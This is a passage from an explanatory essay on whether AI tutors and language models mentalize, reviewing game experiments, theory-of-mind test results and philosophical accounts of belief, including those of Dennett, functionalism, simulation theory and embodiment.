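In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on good moves. Its average score against the most advanced opponent used in training improved by about 16 points as seeker, to +2.3, and by about 13 points as hider, to −1.2. A second version, trained to write out its strategy before moving, also played better. But in a test on records of six games, its forecasts had about two and a half times the error of a constant guess, and its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than a constant guess. Another trained model had apparently learned to exploit one opponent's habit of repeating winning choices. It averaged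 +38 as seeker against that opponent and only +1 against the advanced one.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar weakness. It could use a correct belief about its opponent much better than it could infer one. Its reports of what the opponent believed had about twice the error of a constant guess. When the researchers put the opponent's true belief in the prompt, GPT-5.4 made the best choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. It also did better with true beliefs than with beliefs shuffled between decisions, so the content of the beliefs mattered.

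The AI tutors that received a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, did as well as those that received the right one. The tasks may account for some of this difference. A player with a wrong belief about an opponent loses points in hide-and-seek, while a clear general explanation helps most learners whatever they have misunderstood.

Xie and colleagues supplied the belief in the prompt and did not change anything inside the model, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.4 forms such an estimate on its own. They acknowledge that a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into a choice. Their evidence also comes from a single game against programs, which are much easier to describe than people.

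Still, researchers could measure the same three things separately in a lesson: whether the learner improves, whether the chatbot can predict the learner's next answer, and whether it can name the belief behind that answer. They should also use the constant guess as a baseline, since even the German tutors predicted their pupils' answers slightly less accurately than a constant guess would have.

### Which tests have language models taken?

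Researchers have run at least part of each test on language models, though mostly with invented characters or users:

| Test | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, different knowledge | Zhu and colleagues' paired stories, in which a character sees a change or misses it | Two small models were right on both versions 31% and 37% of the time |
| Misleading cues | Ullman's and de Haan and colleagues' see-through containers with the wrong label | GPT-3.5 went by the label, and newer reasoning models mostly did not |
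| New subject | Ross and Andreas's mystery number machine | GPT-4 identified the learner's false belief 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| Indirect change | Chao and colleagues' cyclist with a broken leg | Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 69% of such changes when asked directly |
| Altered estimate | Chen and colleagues' changes to a chatbot's picture of its user | The chatbot's answers changed to match |

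These results can't be combined into one verdict, because they come from different models, some several years old. The experiments also differ in how closely they resemble explaining. In the paired stories and the stories about containers, the model only answers questions about a character. The mystery machine experiment involved real learners, but the teacher couldn't explain anything in words. Chao and colleagues tested changes in users' lives rather than changes in users' understanding.

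Altering a model's estimate of the listener has produced the clearest positive result, but Chen and colleagues altered a stereotype rather than an estimate of the listener's beliefs. Zhu and colleagues came closer by steering models' answers about false beliefs, though these were again the beliefs of characters in stories.

Writing a task in new words is also easier than finding a new subject for it. Keller and Eisenmann describe theory-of-mind tasks that researchers wrote from scratch so that no model could have memorized them. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on all of them, so it can't be getting everything right from memorized wording alone. But when a new task describes a familiar situation, a model can still rely on what usually happens in that situation.

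### Would people pass?

People would surely fail some of these tests, so failing one wouldn't show that an explainer doesn't mentalize. People got half of the altered stories wrong in Strachan and colleagues' study, and novice tutors noticed only 7% of their pupils' mistaken beliefs.

Hu and colleagues point out that a person or a model can fail the harder altered stories because of demands other than mentalizing, such as remembering more characters or working out what follows from a bag being transparent. They recommend testing these demands separately and comparing models with people's actual scores instead of assuming that people would get everything right.

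The objection is therefore a good reason not to read too much into a failure. Heyes made the same point about chimpanzees, which might understand seeing but still need time to learn that it matters in a particular experiment. The objection is a much weaker reason to dismiss a pass. A chatbot that passes where pattern matching would usually fail has provided evidence of mentalizing, even if many people would have done worse.

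However, a test that people often fail needs more trials. Suppose people who are trying to fit their explanations to the learner adapt in only 40% of novel pairs, compared with 30% for a pattern matcher. If a chatbot adapts in 4 pairs out of 10, the result favours mentalizing by only about 1.25 to 1. With 40 out of 100, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Researchers could measure the human rate by having people take the first four tests through the same chat window. They can't give people the fifth, because nobody knows how to directly edit a single belief that a person holds about a listener.

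Human scores are the right comparison for deciding whether a chatbot does what people do, but they may be too low a standard for deciding whether to rely on it. Hu and colleagues accept that stricter tests make sense when a mistake could harm someone. For example, a chatbot that explains to patients how to take their medicine should notice more than 7% of their mistaken beliefs.

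## If an AI passes every test, is it mentalizing or only imitating it?

Even if a chatbot passed all five tests, philosophers would disagree about whether it was mentalizing, because they disagree about what a belief is.

Their views are easiest to compare using the example of the girl who gets 63 for 182 − 125 because she always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Suppose an AI tutor infers her rule and uses 12 − 5 to show her that it doesn't work. Later she gets the same subtraction as a word problem about a shop that has 182 apples and sells 125. She uses her old rule and answers 63 again, but this time the tutor tells her to check for a careless mistake.

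In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that training a language model to predict the next word doesn't rule out its having beliefs. On their view, the popular argument that such a model can't believe anything about the girl confuses the goal of training with the way the model achieves it. Evolution, similarly, favoured whatever left more descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that one true description of a system doesn't exclude others. For example, people feel cold even though scientists can also describe how their nerve cells register temperature.

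### Predictable as a believer

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) says people predict each other's behaviour by treating someone as rational, working out what that person ought to believe and want, and expecting them to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional strategy, and argues that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts across a great many situations is a believer in the full sense.

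One objection to Dennett's strategy is that it would count everything as a believer, even a lectern, which stays put just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything new, since we already knew what it would do. Attributing beliefs to the tutor does help. Someone who takes the tutor to believe that the girl subtracts the smaller digit from the larger can predict that it will choose a problem with borrowing, without knowing anything about its program.

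Another worry is that beliefs would then exist only in the observer's interpretation. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would have no use for them. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Someone who saw only the movements would not see what they have in common.

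Dennett's view also requires more of a system's internal workings than it first seems to. He is willing to credit a thermostat with a few simple beliefs, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. As a system gains more ways of finding things out and acting on them, fewer interpretations fit. If only the answer 63 triggers a state in the tutor, and the state's only effect is to produce the problem 12 − 5, that state could be about almost anything. If it also led the tutor to predict that the girl would answer 228 for 340 − 128, persisted when the wording changed, and disappeared once she had learned to borrow, it could hardly be about anything but her rule.

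A program that cheated by storing a reply for every possible conversation would need an enormous table. Even if the pupil had only ten possible messages at each of 20 turns, there would be 10²⁰ conversations, or a hundred billion billion. Dennett points out that such numbers soon overwhelm any machine, so a system this flexible probably represents things more compactly. Critics can still insist that a stored table, if someone built one, would have no beliefs.

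Dennett thinks that when the pattern breaks down, as it does in people who deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what someone believes. This fits the tutor, because if we credit it with a belief about the girl's rule, we can predict what it does with columns of digits but not with apples.

### The job a belief does

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads to. In principle, a computer chip could have such states just as a brain does. Functionalists care more than Dennett does about how a system produces its behaviour, since different internal states can produce the same behaviour.

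The job is hard to specify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether agents built on language models have beliefs and desires, describes two ways to do it. Some functionalists rely on common sense. On their view, a belief about the girl comes from evidence about her and, together with a wish to help, guides what the tutor does. A machine could have a state like that. Others, called psychofunctionalists, rely on the science of the human mind, and may deny that a machine has beliefs because its internal workings are so different. Shevlin mentions one such account, on which beliefs grow stronger when left alone and contrary evidence makes people feel bad. Presumably the tutor's estimate of the girl doesn't grow stronger when left alone, and contrary evidence doesn't make the tutor feel bad.

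Shevlin replies that the right level of detail depends on what you want to explain. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision can require that vision involve the kind of light-sensitive cells vertebrates have, but one who studies vision in all animals can't, because insects use a different kind. Likewise, an explanation of how people believe things needs details specific to humans, but we may not need those details to decide whether an AI tutor has grasped what a student thinks.

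He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they often don't work out who did it and why, or otherwise fit the belief into their wider picture of the world. Some philosophers place such states halfway between belief and imagination. The tutor's state is similarly cut off from its other abilities, because that state guides the choice of a counterexample in one format and has no effect in another.

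### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a language model believes. You can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar for the right choice, but a language model can't collect the dollar. Researchers can, however, examine and alter everything inside the model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief, each a matter of degree. They wrote them for a model's beliefs about the world, but the standards can be adapted to its beliefs about a learner:

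- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right where the model ought to be right, for example about pupils whose misconceptions researchers already know.
- **Coherence:** the state fits with the model's other beliefs and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- **Uniformity:** the state takes the same form across subjects, so researchers who can read it for subtraction can also read it for fractions.
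- **Use:** the state helps determine what the model writes.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects what it was trained to detect. Other researchers had trained probes to read whether a model represented a statement as true, and the probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negative statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

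The standards also separate two explanations of the tutor's failure that would produce the same behavior. When the girl answers the question about apples, researchers could check whether the state that represented her rule is active again. If it isn't, the state fails on coherence, and the tutor may only have recognized an arrangement of digits. If it is active but doesn't affect the tutor's response, it fails on use, and the tutor has the right information but doesn't act on it.

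These standards may ask for too much. People successfully attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could look inside a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but point out that people's behaviour offers much more evidence than a language model's. They also describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers couldn't easily read, and it would still have beliefs in some sense.

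### Using a mind of your own

According to simulation theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation and seeing what their own minds come up with. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*. They were arguing against the view that people rely on an unspoken theory of how minds work. An earlier version of the entry says that instead of knowing what makes people tick, "We just do the ticking for them." For example, a teacher might try the girl's sum as though she herself had never heard of borrowing, and write a 3 in the units column.

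Even if mentalizing works only in this way, a tutor may not need a mind of its own to do it, because a program can use its own decision-making to predict someone else's. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) draws on simulation theory for artificial agents that do this. The tutor could apply the girl's rule to the next problem to predict her answer. It might not do this well, since good simulation requires setting aside what you know. In Do and colleagues' study, language models playing pupils often gave up a mistake as soon as they were told it was wrong.

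Simulation theory is also an account of how people mentalize, and it would take a further argument to show that no other method counts.

### Bodies and experience

Other philosophers think the tutor lacks understanding, no matter how good its answers are. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages by matching symbols. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that producing the right output is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese.

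Researchers on embodied cognition emphasize the body's role in thought. In *Minds in movement*, Barrett and Stout (2024) see a deep continuity between physical action and abstract thought, and note that people's bodies align with each other during teaching and learning. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that a system that can't be hungry, tired or at risk has no perspective from which the world could matter to it.

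Shevlin offers a partial reply by distinguishing deep mental concepts from shallow ones. The concept of nausea is deep because it is tied to particular processes in the body, while the concept of belief is shallower because people attribute beliefs based on what someone tends to do. On this view, a tutor without a body could have a belief about how the girl subtracts even if it had no idea how embarrassment feels to her. Psychologists also routinely study unconscious attitudes and motives, so a belief may not require experience. Defenders of embodiment can answer that all thought arises from bodily life, including thought about subtraction, and no conversation with the tutor could settle whether they are right.

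*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this doesn't show that the model has mental states. A map refers to a town without believing anything about it. The paper finds no strong evidence that today's systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

### Playing the part of a tutor

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, and talking about its beliefs as we would about those of a character in a novel. This works well for some of the odder things chatbots write. Shevlin mentions a Claude model that ran a small vending business at Anthropic's office and announced that it would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

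He objects, though, that a role normally has an actor behind it, with real beliefs and intentions. The objection is especially strong for a tutor. An actor in a play can seem to read a pupil's mind without doing so, because the playwright has written both parts. But a real pupil has no script, so an actor who improvises a lesson with her and finds the misconception behind her answers has diagnosed it, even if he is only pretending to be a teacher.

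### Where the verdicts diverge

The table compares the tutor that failed on the apples with one that never fails, whatever the wording.

| View | Does the flawed tutor have a belief about the girl's rule? | Does the perfect tutor? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional strategy | Partly, with no exact answer | Yes |
| Functionalism based on common sense | Partly | Yes, if an internal state does the job |
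| Psychofunctionalism | Probably not | Only if the state works enough like a human belief |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | To a limited degree | Yes, if an internal state meets all four |
| Simulation theory, if only simulation counts | Only if it simulated her reasoning | Only if it simulated her reasoning |
| Views that require a body or experience | No | No |

Further tests could change several verdicts on the flawed tutor, for instance by showing how many other wordings it can handle. More conversation with the perfect tutor would not settle the remaining disagreements, which are about how it works inside, what it is made of, and which of these matter.

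### A formal definition

The computer scientist Fabio Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, thinks that researchers have been trying to build mentalizing machines without first defining what they want. He defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping *f*:

*f*: A × E → M, where each model *m* in M is itself a mapping *m*: E → O

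A is the set of possible agents, E the set of possible situations, M the set of models, and O the set of "insights", such as what an agent intends, feels or will do next. For the girl at her worksheet, *f* produces a model of how she subtracts. Given the problem 340 − 128, that model might return the insights that she will answer 228 and that she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

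In a second version, *f* takes only a class of agents and leaves the situation to the model:

*f*(τ): 2ᴬ → M

Here 2ᴬ is the set of all classes of agents, and τ marks the times at which the system updates *f* from experience. A class can be as broad as all children learning subtraction or as narrow as this one girl. A tutor can therefore start with a stereotype and move to a model of the individual, as Buhl and colleagues think human explainers do.

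The definition fits functionalism best because it specifies inputs and outputs, applies to both natural and artificial observers, and doesn't mention bodies or experience. Cuzzolin also calls his standpoint realist and treats the learner's mental states as real but hidden. He borrows from simulation theory in the principles that accompany the definition. Under these principles, a machine with no evidence about others should start by simulating them with its own thinking. It should then combine simulation with hypothesis testing, and look for new evidence when it is unsure.

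But the definition doesn't specify what counts as solving the problem it describes. A tutor that learned to return "she has understood" for every pupil would still have a mapping of the right form. The definition also doesn't require the tutor to use its inferences about pupils when deciding what to say.

### Why feeling understood settles nothing

A tutor that adapts well is likely to seem to the girl as though it has a mind, so her sense that it understands her may not settle the question. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They were persuaded mostly by adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, and less by expressions of empathy. Shevlin also points out that companies deliberately design chatbots to be humanlike.

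Macrine proposed the Embodied Hijack hypothesis to explain why such impressions persist even in people who know that a chatbot has no mind. Throughout human evolution, only living bodies that could be hurt or die could hold a fluent, responsive conversation. The brain therefore treats such conversation as a sign that somebody is there, even when the person knows it comes from a program.

To test this, Macrine proposes an experiment with two systems that run on the same language model. One uses only text, and the other also has a voice and refers to itself as "I". Researchers would tell all participants that neither system has a mind. If the hypothesis is right, people will describe the two systems the same way afterwards, but will trust the one with the voice more and tell it more about themselves. If their trust instead follows their stated beliefs, or is the same for both systems, that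 would count against the hypothesis.

The hypothesis assumes part of what is in dispute. Macrine calls the impression a mistake because she thinks the relevant kind of agency requires a living body that maintains itself. A functionalist could reject that premise and still accept all her predictions, since a voice could strengthen the impression whether or not the system had a mind. The experiment also couldn't show that evolution produced the expectation, because anyone who grew up before chatbots could have learned it from having fluent conversations only with people.

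The girl's feeling that the tutor understands her is poor evidence that it does, because a warm voice might strengthen that feeling without changing the tutor's estimate of how she subtracts. She could test this better by asking it to predict her next answer.
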